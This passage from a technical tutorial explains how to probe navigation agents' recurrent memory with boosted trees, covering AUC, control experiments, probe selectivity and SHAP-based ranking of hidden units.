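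AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. In the worked example it is 1 after the first tree, even though the probabilities are only 0.56 and 0.44. This makes it useful for rare events such as collisions. If 2% of the rows were collisions, a model that always predicted "no collision" would be right 98% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5. The same property can make a probe look more useful than it is. With an AUC of 0.75 and the 68% threshold, only about 4% of the rows that the probe flagged would be real collisions.

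### Trees compared with linear probes and small neural networks

For a yes/no concept, a linear probe is usually a logistic regression, which converts the weighted sum of the units into a probability. If a single unit carries the information, the probability can only rise or fall steadily as that unit's activation increases.

Suppose a unit climbs from −1 when the target is far to the agent's left to 1 when it is far to the right. The concept "target straight ahead" is then true only in the middle of the unit's range:

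| Unit value | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target straight ahead | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |

A linear probe of this unit has an AUC of 0.5, because it ranks four of the eight yes/no pairs correctly and the other four incorrectly. A tree needs two comparisons to separate the yes and no examples. Starting from a probability of 0.5 with $\lambda = 1$, a first split at −0.35 has a gain of only 0.133, but a second split at 0.35 has a gain of 0.667 and completes the separation. A linear probe of all 512 units might still succeed if some other unit is high only when the target is ahead.

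Boosted trees can miss patterns too. If an obstacle shows up only in whether two units have the same sign, a tree that checks both signs can detect it, but XGBoost may never build that tree. If the four sign combinations are equally common, a split on either unit leaves equal numbers of blocked and free rows on each side, so the gradients cancel and the gain is zero. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* warns of edge cases like this, which arise because the library adds one split at a time and considers one input at a time. Real data are rarely so evenly balanced, so one of the two units will usually have a small positive gain, but an irrelevant unit among the other 510 could easily have a larger one by chance.

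Linear probes have an advantage when the information is spread across many units. Suppose distance is the sum of contributions from a hundred independent units, each accounting for 1% of its variance. A linear probe can add up all hundred, whereas each path through a tree of depth 10 can check at most ten, and each check only tests whether a unit's value is above or below a threshold. Boosting can approach the same answer over many trees, but each split has a small gain that is hard to distinguish from chance.

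The kind of code a GRU uses seems to depend on its size and its task. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to memorise up to nine symbols and repeat them. They then rotated the hidden state, so that each part could mix many units, and tried to change one remembered symbol by replacing one part. This linear intervention almost never worked in networks with 48 or 64 units. Those networks stored all the symbols in the same directions at different magnitudes, and an intervention designed for that scheme succeeded 83% and 87% of the time, respectively. The linear intervention worked 91% of the time with 512 units, the same size as the navigation agents' memory, and was nearly perfect with 1,024.

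This gives some reason to expect a linear probe to do well on the navigation agents, but not a strong one. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a GRU stores each item in its own subspace if it has enough room for its task, and 512 units may be plenty for nine symbols but not for a furnished house. The rotation also matters for trees. A linear probe does equally well whether the information lies in one unit or in a weighted mixture of fifty, but a tree splits on one unit at a time and has to approximate the mixture in steps. In the GRU with 1,024 units, separate groups of individual units stored separate symbols, which would suit a tree.

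A small neural network can handle both kinds of pattern. Its first layer computes weighted sums of the units, and its second can combine them, for example by subtracting one S-shaped curve from another to leave a bump in the middle of the range. A network needs more tuning, however. In a study of language models, Kantamneni and colleagues tuned the depth, width, learning rate and weight decay of their network probes, as well as eight settings for XGBoost. They trained both, along with logistic regression and two other methods, on 113 yes/no prediction tasks.

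For each task, they chose the kind of probe with the best AUC on validation data and reported its AUC on separate test data. The same approach would work for navigation agents if no episode were split across the training, validation and test sets. Comparing the probes would also be informative, because if a linear probe matched the boosted trees on distance to the target but did much worse on reachability, the agent would probably be encoding the two in different ways.

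### Trees are insensitive to scale

To find a split, XGBoost sorts the rows by a unit's value and adds up gradients in that order. It uses only the order of the values, as the loop in Chen and Guestrin's split-finding algorithm shows. If every unit value in the worked example were 10,000 times smaller, the threshold would shrink by the same factor, but the gain, the leaves and the predictions would not change. The same is true with quantile bins, because the same rows still fall into the same bins.

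Linear probes are more sensitive than trees to the scale of their inputs. Researchers usually penalise large weights to limit overfitting, which discourages a probe from using units that vary little. A unit that varies by only 0.0002, for example, needs a weight of 10,000 to move the log-odds by 2. The standard remedy is to rescale every input to the same spread before training. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of language models, does this for its logistic regressions, and computes the rescaling separately for each training subset so that no information leaks from the held-out data.

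Skipping the rescaling is convenient with trees, but it lets them use differences too small for the agent's own layers to use. In the shrunken example, the unit's lowest and highest values differ by 0.00017. If the policy layer gives that unit a weight of 5 for "move forward", going from the lowest value to the highest changes that action's score by 0.00085 and the odds of moving forward by less than 0.1%. The tree still separates blocked from free perfectly. The PointNav results include a nearly constant unit that raises this problem.

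An agent could amplify a tiny signal enough to matter, but only with weights in the thousands, which a researcher can check for. A researcher can also round all activations to two decimal places and retrain the trees. If the score drops sharply, the probe was relying on differences too small to have much effect on the policy layer. Linear probes trained on rescaled activations need the same check, because rescaling makes a tiny variation count as much as a large one.

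### Can a person interpret a sum of deep trees?

A single tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, and a person can read the path to each leaf as a rule. A hundred trees of depth 10 can have more than 100,000 leaves in total, and each prediction adds up the values of one leaf from every tree. Nobody can read such a model and explain how it predicts the distance from the hidden units.

Another advantage of boosted trees is that iSEE can quickly compute their exact SHAP values, which it uses to rank the hidden units. Computing these values directly for an arbitrary model would mean considering every subset of the 512 units, or about $10^{154}$ subsets. For trees, a special algorithm avoids this by working through the branches, while a neural network probe would normally need an approximation. Boosted trees also train in a few seconds, so they are practical for studying dozens of concepts and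 several agents.

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguished between interpretable and explained models. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it produces its output. An explained model remains a black box, and a second method is used to explain it afterwards. Rudin warned that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model, because it would then be the same model. She argued for using interpretable models instead of black boxes in decisions such as bail and parole.

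By that standard, a sum of depth-10 trees is an explained model. SHAP explains the trees, and the trees describe a relation between the agent's memory and its surroundings. Only the first step is exact. The shares add up correctly for the tree's prediction, but they may reveal little about how the agent works if the tree uses the hidden units differently than the agent does.

A researcher who wants an interpretable probe can limit its size and measure how much accuracy it loses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* restricts its logistic regressions to 1, 20 or 100 features extracted from a language model's activations. The same limits would work for hidden units. If a probe with one unit and one threshold predicted obstacles almost as well as the full set of trees, it could be written as a one-line rule that a person could read. If accuracy kept rising up to 100 units and beyond,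 a short list of important units would leave out much of what the probe uses.

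## Checking a probe's score against controls

An AUC of 0.75 for an obstacle ahead means that boosted trees can recover some information about obstacles from the agent's hidden units, but it doesn't show where that information came from. The agent may have learned to register obstacles during training. An untrained network of the same design might score equally well because it passes recent images along. The presence of an obstacle could also be easy to read from a single input, or the trees might compute it from image features that the agent stores for some other reason. Researchers can tell these explanations apart with controls, which repeat the measurement with one possible source of the score removed or isolated.

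### What an untrained network already carries

Dwivedi and colleagues use as a baseline an untrained agent that follows the same human routes as the trained agent, and they train new trees on the untrained agent's hidden units. Such trees can score well above chance because a recurrent network with random weights still retains some information about its recent inputs.

The GRU equations show why. Random weights centred on zero push the update gate above 0.5 about as often as below it. Suppose the gate is exactly 0.5 for every unit, and ignore the effect of the old hidden state on the candidate. Then

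$$
h_t \approx \tfrac12\tanh(Wx_t) + \tfrac14\tanh(Wx_{t-1}) + \tfrac18\tanh(Wx_{t-2}) + \dots
$$

The hidden state is a fading average of past observations, in which the last four have 94% of the weight. The matrix $W$ scrambles every observation in the same way. With 512 random weighted sums, similar views stay close together and different views stay apart, so a probe can learn to undo much of the scrambling. In reservoir computing, engineers use this effect deliberately. They leave the weights of a recurrent network (the reservoir) random and train only a simple model to read its state, like a probe on an untrained agent.

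In language research, a probe can score almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) passed word vectors from ELMo, a language model, through an untrained LSTM, a gated recurrent network similar to a GRU. A linear probe on the output identified parts of speech, such as noun or verb, with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for the first layer of trained ELMo. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) separated the contribution of the random layers from that of the word vectors. Their probe's accuracy was 91.3% on the word vectors alone, 95.7% after random layers and 97.8% after trained ones, so about two-thirds of the improvement required no training of those layers.

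The 2022 study uses two untrained baselines. One has a random GRU behind a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The other has a random SimpleConv encoder and a random GRU. The trained ResNet agent uses the same ImageNet encoder with frozen weights, so any advantage over its baseline must come from training the layers after the encoder. The trained SimpleConv agent also had to learn to process images, so its advantage combines better vision with better memory. For example, it could beat its baseline on obstacles just because a random encoder detects edges poorly.

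A random GRU also forgets quickly, so it is a weak baseline for anything that requires memory. If training only raised the update gates from 0.5 to 0.95, the trained agent would do better on visit history without learning anything specific about places. A fairer baseline would match the trained agent's weights more closely. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) built one for language models by drawing new random weights with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. On several measures, these networks resembled the trained model more than the model's own starting weights did.

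Heap and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for rewriting a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. A language model describes each feature in words, and the description scores well if a model can use it to pick out the text where the feature is active. In many settings, the features of random networks scored about as well as those of trained ones. When the researchers gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared, scores fell to near chance. This suggests that much of the structure came from the text and that the random networks preserved it.

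Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, while those from trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was also wider for small models, and earlier work on chess-playing models had found a clear advantage for trained networks. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a good average score doesn't prove that a network has learned anything interesting. The same problem probably arises in navigation agents for concepts that are obvious from a single image, and less so for concepts that require memory.

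Conversely, equal scores for a trained and an untrained agent don't show that training taught the agent nothing. A linear probe for part of speech reached 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, barely above the 96.3% it reached on an untrained network. But Hewitt and Liang found that individual words were much easier to recognise from the untrained network's vectors, so its probe could rely more on memorising each word's usual part of speech. The trained layer had discarded some of the detail that identifies words and still supported about the same accuracy. An untrained navigation agent could likewise match a trained one on obstacles because it holds more raw image detail for the trees to use.

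### Taking a sensor away

A PointNav agent receives both an image and the displacement to its goal, so a probe's score could depend on either. To find out which, the researcher replaces one input along the same routes, records the hidden states again and trains new trees on them. Dwivedi and colleagues tested both inputs this way, replacing the position sensor's output with random noise in one test and the image with zeros in the other.

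Training new trees on the altered hidden states is important because trees fitted to the normal states might fail just from values crossing their thresholds, even if the information was still there.

The two results do not add up to the original score. If the image and the position sensor both indicate that the agent has just moved forward, removing either one may not change the score, although removing both would eliminate that information. If the score stays the same without the image, the image was unnecessary, but it may still have contributed to the original score.

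Replacing the sensor's images with zeros gives the GRU the same image input at every step, while replacing them with fresh noise changes the gates and overwrites the memory each time. An agent trained on ordinary rooms has had neither as input. A milder replacement would be the sensor's readings from another episode, which have realistic values but are unrelated to the agent's current surroundings.

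A more revealing test for an ObjectNav agent is to keep the images and route the same and change only the goal from "bowl" to "chair". If the hidden state tracks the current target, a probe for whether the bowl is visible should get worse. If the probe's score stays the same, the hidden state probably contains information about visible objects in general, which any image encoder might provide.

### Training the same trees on the inputs

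The hidden state is a fixed function of what the agent has observed so far, so it cannot contain more information about the world than those observations:

$$
I(c_t;\, h_t) \;\le\; I(c_t;\, x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)
$$

Here $I(a; b)$ is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing $b$ reduces uncertainty about $a$. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used the same rule to argue that BERT, a language model, cannot hold more grammatical information about a sentence than the sentence itself contains. A network can still keep useful information and put it in a form that is easier to use.

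For a navigation agent, the practical control is to train the same kind of trees on the current input $x_t$. If they perform as well as the trees trained on $h_t$, the comparison gives no evidence that the agent's memory adds information. If they do worse, the researcher can add inputs from the last few steps to see whether those explain the difference. In PointNav, the agent receives the distance to the target directly, so decoding that distance from $h_t$ is not evidence of memory.

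A control tree trained on images should receive them in the form that the encoder passes to the GRU. A tree trained on raw pixels could only compare one pixel at a time with a threshold, and would predict so poorly that almost any hidden state would look good by comparison. The encoder output is large, however, with 1,568 numbers per step in the AllenAct baseline described earlier. A window of ten steps would have 15,680 columns for only 28,000 rows, so the researcher would need to compress the output first.

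Pimentel and colleagues found that BERT had only a small advantage over fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits before probing, 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 bits with BERT, a difference of 0.16 bits between the two. In Turkish, BERT appeared to do worse than fastText, although in theory BERT's vectors determine the word and so must contain at least as much information. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such negative results to the difficulty of estimating these quantities from limited data. A small difference between trees trained on $h_t$ and trees trained on $x_t$ could have the same cause.

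Dwivedi and colleagues report scores for untrained agents and for missing sensors, but none for trees trained on raw inputs, on shuffled labels or on a correlated concept.

### Labels that the hidden state should not predict

The simplest test of the probe is to shuffle the labels among the rows and retrain the trees. Their score on held-out episodes should then be at chance. If it isn't, the procedure has a flaw, such as a label column left among the inputs.

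Shuffling labels row by row makes the significance test too lenient. Real labels change slowly, so they can line up by accident with a hidden unit that also changes slowly. Shuffled labels almost never do, because they jump at random. A better control shifts all the labels within an episode by, say, 100 steps and moves those that fall off the end to the beginning. The labels then change as slowly as before but no longer match the hidden states at the same steps. The shift also preserves each episode's average distance to the target, so a probe that only tells large rooms from small ones will still score above chance, and the control shows how much of the original score came from room size.

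A probe can also score well by tracking time within the episode. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, using probes to predict whether inserting a given hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Because earlier positions succeed more often than later ones, its controls shuffle the real labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for another. The equivalent control in navigation exchanges labels between episodes at the same step number, so it keeps any advantage from knowing how long the agent has been moving.

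For continuous concepts, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) offers a convenient score. It repeats the shuffled-label control ten times and computes

$$
\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on real labels}}{\text{error on shuffled labels}}
$$

If a probe's typical error is 0.89 m on real distances and 1.00 m on shuffled ones, the proportional reduction in error is 0.11. This score can make a probe that overfits look better than it is. If deep trees fit chance patterns in the shuffled labels and the error on those labels rises to 1.15 m, the reduction becomes 0.23, although the real predictions are no better. The researcher should also compare the probe with a constant guess.

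Hewitt and Liang devised a harder kind of control. In their control task, each word gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever the word appears. A probe can learn this only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as

$$
\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}
$$

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The neural network could have got much of its real-task score by memorising words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probe scores.

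A control task for navigation needs something that recurs the way words do in text, such as places. A researcher could randomly label each grid position in a room yes or no and test whether the trees learn the labels. In the 2022 study, the training episodes come from the agents' training rooms and the validation episodes from different rooms, so the trees would score at chance on this control however well they memorised. For the same reason, memorised places cannot have raised the real validation scores. To measure how well the trees can memorise, the researcher would need extra test episodes in the training rooms.

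A high control score may reflect the agent's representation as well as the trees. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on a control task, although other tests suggested that it was unusually selective. The paper's explanation is that the representation itself can help with a random task. If an agent's memory encodes its position well, the trees can easily learn a random label for each place.

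### When another concept explains the score

Many navigation concepts vary together. A nearby target covers more pixels and counts as visible more often, so trees that seem to recover distance might only be using a hidden unit that tracks the target's size in the image.

For the corresponding control, the researcher first trains trees to predict distance using only the true area and visibility labels, then adds the hidden units and checks whether the score improves. The researcher can also score the probe only on time steps when the target is out of view. Area and visibility are then both zero, so neither can help the probe, and a good score suggests memory or some other clue about the room.

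Comparing objects of different sizes also helps to separate distance from apparent size. A television three times as wide and tall as a picture frame covers the same area of the image at three times the distance. If the trees predict the same distance for both, they are probably relying on apparent size.

Controlling for the target's size and visibility can remove too much from a probe's score. An agent that has learned to find a bowl in a cluttered kitchen has learned something important, even if its only indication of distance is the bowl's size. The controlled score measures only what the hidden units add about distance beyond size and visibility, so it leaves out some of what the agent has learned about the target.

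### An invented example

The numbers in the following table are invented. Suppose trees trained on an ObjectNav agent's hidden units predict the distance to the target with a correlation of 0.80. The last column is the squared correlation.

| What the trees receive | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent's hidden state | 0.80 | 64% |
| The same, with time-shifted labels | 0.10 | 1% |
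| The trained agent's hidden state with a blank image | 0.15 | 2% |
| Untrained agent's hidden state | 0.60 | 36% |
| Current encoder output | 0.65 | 42% |
| Target area and visibility | 0.70 | 49% |
| Untrained hidden state, encoder output, area and visibility | 0.78 | 61% |
| All of these and the trained hidden state | 0.81 | 66% |

The control with time-shifted labels rules out room size as the main explanation, and the control with a blank image shows that almost all the information comes from vision. The untrained agent's hidden state, the current image features and the target's size contain partly different information, and together they explain 61% of the variance. Adding the trained hidden state raises this to 66%, so only about 5 percentage points require training and go beyond the target's size and visibility. Training seems to add 28 points when the untrained agent is the only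 control, because that comparison doesn't account for the image features or the target's size.

Even those 5 points may be noise. The two scores are 0.78 and 0.81, and the standard error of a correlation near 0.8 is about 0.01 if the validation rows are equivalent to 1,000 independent observations, and over 0.02 if they are equivalent to 200. Both scores come from the same episodes, so some of their errors cancel in the difference. Resampling whole episodes would better estimate the uncertainty in that difference.

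### How powerful a probe should be

Researchers disagree about what makes a good probe. Hewitt and Liang favour selective probes. They point out that if a representation preserves its whole input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from it, so the probe's success is weak evidence about the representation. When they cut the hidden layer of their neural network probes from 1,000 units to 10, the probes became more selective and lost almost no accuracy in predicting parts of speech. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, did not consistently make probes more selective.

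Pimentel and colleagues take the opposite view and recommend the strongest probe available. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, for which any probe gives a lower bound:

$$
I(c;\, h) \;\ge\; \mathbb{H}(c) - L
$$

Here $\mathbb{H}(c)$ is the label's entropy, or its uncertainty in bits before anyone looks at the hidden state, and $L$ is the probe's expected log loss on new data. If the way ahead is blocked half the time, the entropy is 1 bit. A probe that is always 75% confident and right 75% of the time has a loss of 0.81 bits, so the hidden state must contain at least 0.19 bits about obstacles. A better probe lowers the loss and raises this lower bound. They also object to penalising memorisation, because it is part of knowing a language, and note that a simple lookup table is the best possible model for a control task.

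Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, by their argument, a perfect probe would recover everything the representation retains from its input. If a network preserved the whole input, the probe would therefore reveal nothing about how the network had organised that information. They suggest that future work should measure how easy information is to extract. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, compared selectivity with the information gain that Pimentel and colleagues use. They found that the two criteria usually favour the same probes, so the criteria may disagree less in practice than in theory.

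Voita and Titov measure ease of extraction with description length, the number of bits needed to send someone the labels if they already have the hidden states. Their online code starts by sending a small block of labels without a model. Sender and receiver both train the same probe on that block and use it to compress the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, until no labels remain. The cost is

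$$
L_{\text{online}} = n_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{block } k+1} \log_2 p_k(c_t \mid h_t)
$$

where $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $K$ is the number of possible labels, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $p_k$ is the probability from the probe trained on blocks 1 to $k$. A pattern that the probe can learn from a few examples gives a short code. On ELMo's word vectors, a neural network probe scored higher on Hewitt and Liang's control task than on real parts of speech, 96.3% against 93.7%. The control labels nevertheless took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. The ranking by description length was right for all ten probe settings they tried, and the ranking by accuracy was wrong for eight. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same approach, so it remains in use.

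These positions lead to different experiments on the depth-10 trees in iSEE. Hewitt and Liang would reduce the depth and number of trees until the control score drops, and keep the smallest model that still predicts the real concept well.

Pimentel and colleagues' approach would keep a depth of 10 only if it gives the lowest loss on held-out episodes, which is far from certain. Deep trees are often overconfident. If they are 99% confident but right only 75% of the time, the loss is about 1.67 bits, and the bound falls below zero even though the AUC may be unchanged. A shallow tree or a linear probe could be the stronger probe.

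The researcher could compute a description length by training the trees on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 of the 59 training episodes and using each fit to predict the next block of episodes. This requires six fits per concept, and the researcher must first sort continuous concepts, such as distance, into bins. The result would measure how easily *trees* can extract a concept, so rotating the hidden state would lengthen the code even though it removes no information.

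The choice of probe matters less when the same trees probe both a trained and an untrained agent, but it still affects the comparison. In Hewitt and Liang's task of linking each word to the word it grammatically depends on, trained ELMo led the untrained network by 9.8 points with a simple probe (89.7% to 79.9%) and by 6.0 points with a neural-network probe (92.5% to 86.5%). The stronger probe learned more of the task itself, which made ELMo's training look less important. Depth-10 trees may do the same, so scores at several depths would be more informative than a score at one depth.

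A final control randomises the interpretability tool instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of an autoencoder at random values and applied it to trained language models. The partly random autoencoder nearly matched fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for probing. On artificial data with known features, three of four standard autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. A researcher could run a similar control on iSEE by choosing the splits in each tree at random and fitting only the leaf values. If the predictions were almost as good as those of normally trained trees, a high score would be weak evidence that XGBoost had picked out the hidden units that matter.

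## Finding which hidden units a prediction rests on

A probe that passes its controls shows that the hidden state carries information about a concept, but not which of the 512 units the probe relies on. To rank the units, Dwivedi and colleagues use SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides each of the trees' predictions among the units. SHAP explains only the probe's predictions and does not account for the agent's policy layer, so a unit can get a large share even if the agent's movements never depend on it.

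### Dividing one prediction among the units

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them to split a payoff among players who earn it together. Here the players are hidden units, and the payoff is the difference between the trees' prediction for one time step and their average prediction.

Suppose a person has to guess the trees' output without seeing any of the units. The best guess is the average prediction, called the base value. The units' activations are then revealed one at a time, and the guess changes until, with all of them revealed, it equals the actual prediction. Each unit gets credit for the change that occurs when it is revealed. That change depends on what the person already knew, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

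$$
\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(P_i^R\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i^R\big)\Big]
$$

$M$ is the number of units, $R$ runs over all $M!$ orderings of the units, and $P_i^R$ is the set of units that come before unit $i$ in $R$. The function $v(S)$ gives the expected prediction when we know only the values of the units in $S$.

Many orders put the same units before unit $i$. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, group those orders together and write the same quantity as a sum over subsets of $N$, the set of all units:

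$$
\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]
$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the units in $S$ come before unit $i$. With three units, it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the other two units alone, and 1/3 for both together. The main text of the 2022 study instead describes a plain average over all subsets, which would weight each of the four by 1/4. This gives the Banzhaf value, whose shares need not add up to the prediction. The formula in the study's appendix correctly averages over orders.

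Take a tree that outputs 1 if units A and B are both high and 0 otherwise, and suppose each unit is high half the time, independently of the other. The base value is 0.25. At a time step when both are high, revealing A first raises the expected output to 0.5, and revealing B then raises it to 1. A gets 0.25 and B gets 0.5. In the other order the two amounts swap, so each unit's average is 0.375. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

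| A | B | Output | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| high | low | 0 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| low | high | 0 | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| low | low | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

In every row, the base value plus the two shares equals the output, a property Lundberg and colleagues call local accuracy. They list two more properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent input gets a share of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input has a larger effect, that input's share never falls. For a given $v$, Shapley values are the only additive shares with all three properties.

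### Why not use the trees' own gain scores?

XGBoost already computes a score for each input, the total gain of all the splits that use it, but this score violates consistency. Lundberg and colleagues show this with two small trees that predict disease risk from fever and cough. In the first tree, the risk is 80 if a patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise. The second tree adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough, so cough matters more than in the first, and more than fever.

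This example assumes equally many patients with each combination of symptoms. The first tree splits on fever and then on cough. The fever split reduces the squared error by 1,600 and the cough split by 3,200. Cough is more informative in the second tree, so that tree splits on it first. There, the cough split reduces the error by 2,500 and the fever split by 3,200. Cough's gain is lower than in the first tree and ranks below fever's, even though its effect is larger, because the first split in an AND-like pattern gets little credit. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley values are 30 each in the first tree, and 35 for cough and 30 for fever in the second.

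A ranking of hidden units by gain could be wrong in the same way whenever the trees combine two units. Counting how often the trees split on each unit is also an inconsistent measure.

### How TreeSHAP avoids the subsets

Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP algorithm avoids summing over all subsets of the 512 units. It can do this because a tree of depth 10 tests at most 10 units on the way to any leaf, and revealing any other unit doesn't affect whether a row reaches that leaf.

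The direct method goes through the tree once for every subset. At each split, it follows the branch that matches the unit's value if the unit is revealed. If the unit is unrevealed, it follows both branches and weights each by the proportion of training rows that took it. TreeSHAP sends all the subsets down the tree together and tracks the fraction that reaches each leaf. It keeps a separate count for each subset size because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on size. When a path tests the same unit a second time, the algorithm undoes that unit's first contribution to the count before adding the new one, so no unit counts twice.

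The Shapley values for a sum of trees are the sums of the values for each tree, so the algorithm can process the trees separately. With $M$ inputs and $T$ trees, each with at most $L$ leaves and a maximum depth of $D$, it reduces the running time from order $TL2^M$ to order $TLD^2$. For 100 full trees of depth 10, that is about ten million steps per prediction. Lundberg and colleagues report 0.08 seconds per prediction for 1,000 trees of that depth with 100 inputs. At that speed, 100 trees and 20,000 validation rows would take under three minutes.

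### Two versions that treat correlated units differently

The formula does not specify what $v(S)$ should be when units are correlated, as hidden units in a GRU usually are. If units A and B tend to be high together, learning that B is high makes it likely that A is high too, so defining $v(S)$ requires deciding whether revealing B should change the expected value of A.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes two approaches. The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP uses the weights already stored in the tree, as in the direct method above. The interventional version replaces the units that have not been revealed with their values from a set of background rows, runs the tree on each resulting row, and averages the outputs. The paper calls this version independent because the replacement values do not depend on the revealed ones. According to the SHAP library's documentation, 100 to 1,000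 random background rows are enough, and the running time grows in proportion to their number.

The choice can reverse a ranking. The earlier tree outputs 1 if A and B are both high. Suppose now that A and B are correlated, and both are high 40% of the time instead of 25%. Each is still high half the time on its own, and the base value is now 0.4. Suppose also that the tree tests A first, and that both are high at the time step in question.

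If only A is revealed, the row goes to the test of B, where 80% of the training rows had B high, so the path-dependent value is 0.8. If only B is revealed, the tree has to start with a test of A. It gives half the weight to each branch and returns 0.5, ignoring the fact that A is high in 80% of the rows where B is high. A's share is therefore the average of 0.4 and 0.5, and B's is the average of 0.1 and 0.2. A tree that tests B first computes exactly the same function, but its shares are the other way round:

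| Version of TreeSHAP | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree tests A first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests B first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The data don't distinguish A from B, so a trivial difference in the training rows could decide which one the tree tests first and therefore which one gets three times the credit. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* likewise gives two trees that compute the same function, yet path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks their features differently. Interventional values avoid this problem because they depend only on the function.

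Dwivedi and colleagues don't name the version of TreeSHAP they used in either the 2022 paper or the front page of their code repository. The path-dependent version is more likely, because the appendix defines $v(S)$ as the expected output conditional on the revealed units, which that version approximates. An older edition of the SHAP documentation also lists it as the default when a script supplies no background rows. Anyone repeating the study can compute both versions. If a unit ranks near the top in one and far down in the other, its rank probably depends on where the trees happened to place their splits.

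### From single predictions to a ranking

Each SHAP value applies to one unit at one time step. To rank the units for a concept, Dwivedi and colleagues take the absolute values of each unit's SHAP values and average them over the validation rows:

$$
\text{importance}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |\phi_{i,t}|
$$

The example with independent units shows why the absolute value is necessary. A's four shares are +0.375, +0.125, −0.375 and −0.125, which average to zero, while their absolute values average to 0.25.

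For a yes/no concept, XGBoost's shares are in log-odds, so a share's effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. A share of +0.5 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.97.

Averaging also favours units that matter a little in every row over units that matter a lot in a few rows. A unit that adds 3 to the log-odds in 1% of the rows and nothing in the rest has an importance of 0.03, so it ranks below a unit that always shifts the log-odds by 0.05. For rare events such as collisions, the researcher should also average over just the rows where the event occurs.

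A more basic limitation is that the ranking measures how far a unit moves the prediction, regardless of whether the prediction becomes more accurate. The 2022 paper describes a unit's contribution as a change in the model's "prediction capability", but its formula contains no labels. If the deep trees have fitted a chance pattern involving a unit, that unit can rank highly even though it makes the predictions worse. This is a real possibility for a probe with an AUC of 0.75.

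One check is to shuffle a unit's values among the validation rows and measure how much the probe's score drops. Another is to use the SHAP library to split the log loss, instead of the prediction, among the units, so that each unit's share shows how much it raised or lowered the error. This works only with the interventional version.

The ranking uses no labels from the validation episodes, so the researcher can still test the selected units on those episodes. Ranking by validation AUC would require a third set of episodes for the final score.

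### Reading a beeswarm plot

The study's repository includes a script that draws a beeswarm plot for any concept. The plot has one row for each of the top units, in order of importance. Each dot is a time step, and its horizontal position shows the unit's SHAP value, with positive values to the right of the centre line. The dot's colour shows whether the unit's activation was low or high.

If the high-activation dots are on the right and the low-activation dots are on the left, higher activations of the unit raise the prediction. Unit 10 has this pattern for target visibility. Unit 402 has the opposite pattern for reachability. The reachability labels are 1 for free and 0 for blocked, so high activations of unit 402 push the prediction toward blocked.

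Other patterns are harder to describe as a positive or negative correlation. For the concept "target straight ahead", the unit from the earlier comparison with linear probes that tracks the target's direction would have its middle activations on the right and both extremes on the left. Dots of the same colour can also be far apart, which is a sign that the trees combine the unit with others. In the table for A and B, for example, A's share when A is high is +0.375 or +0.125, depending on B.

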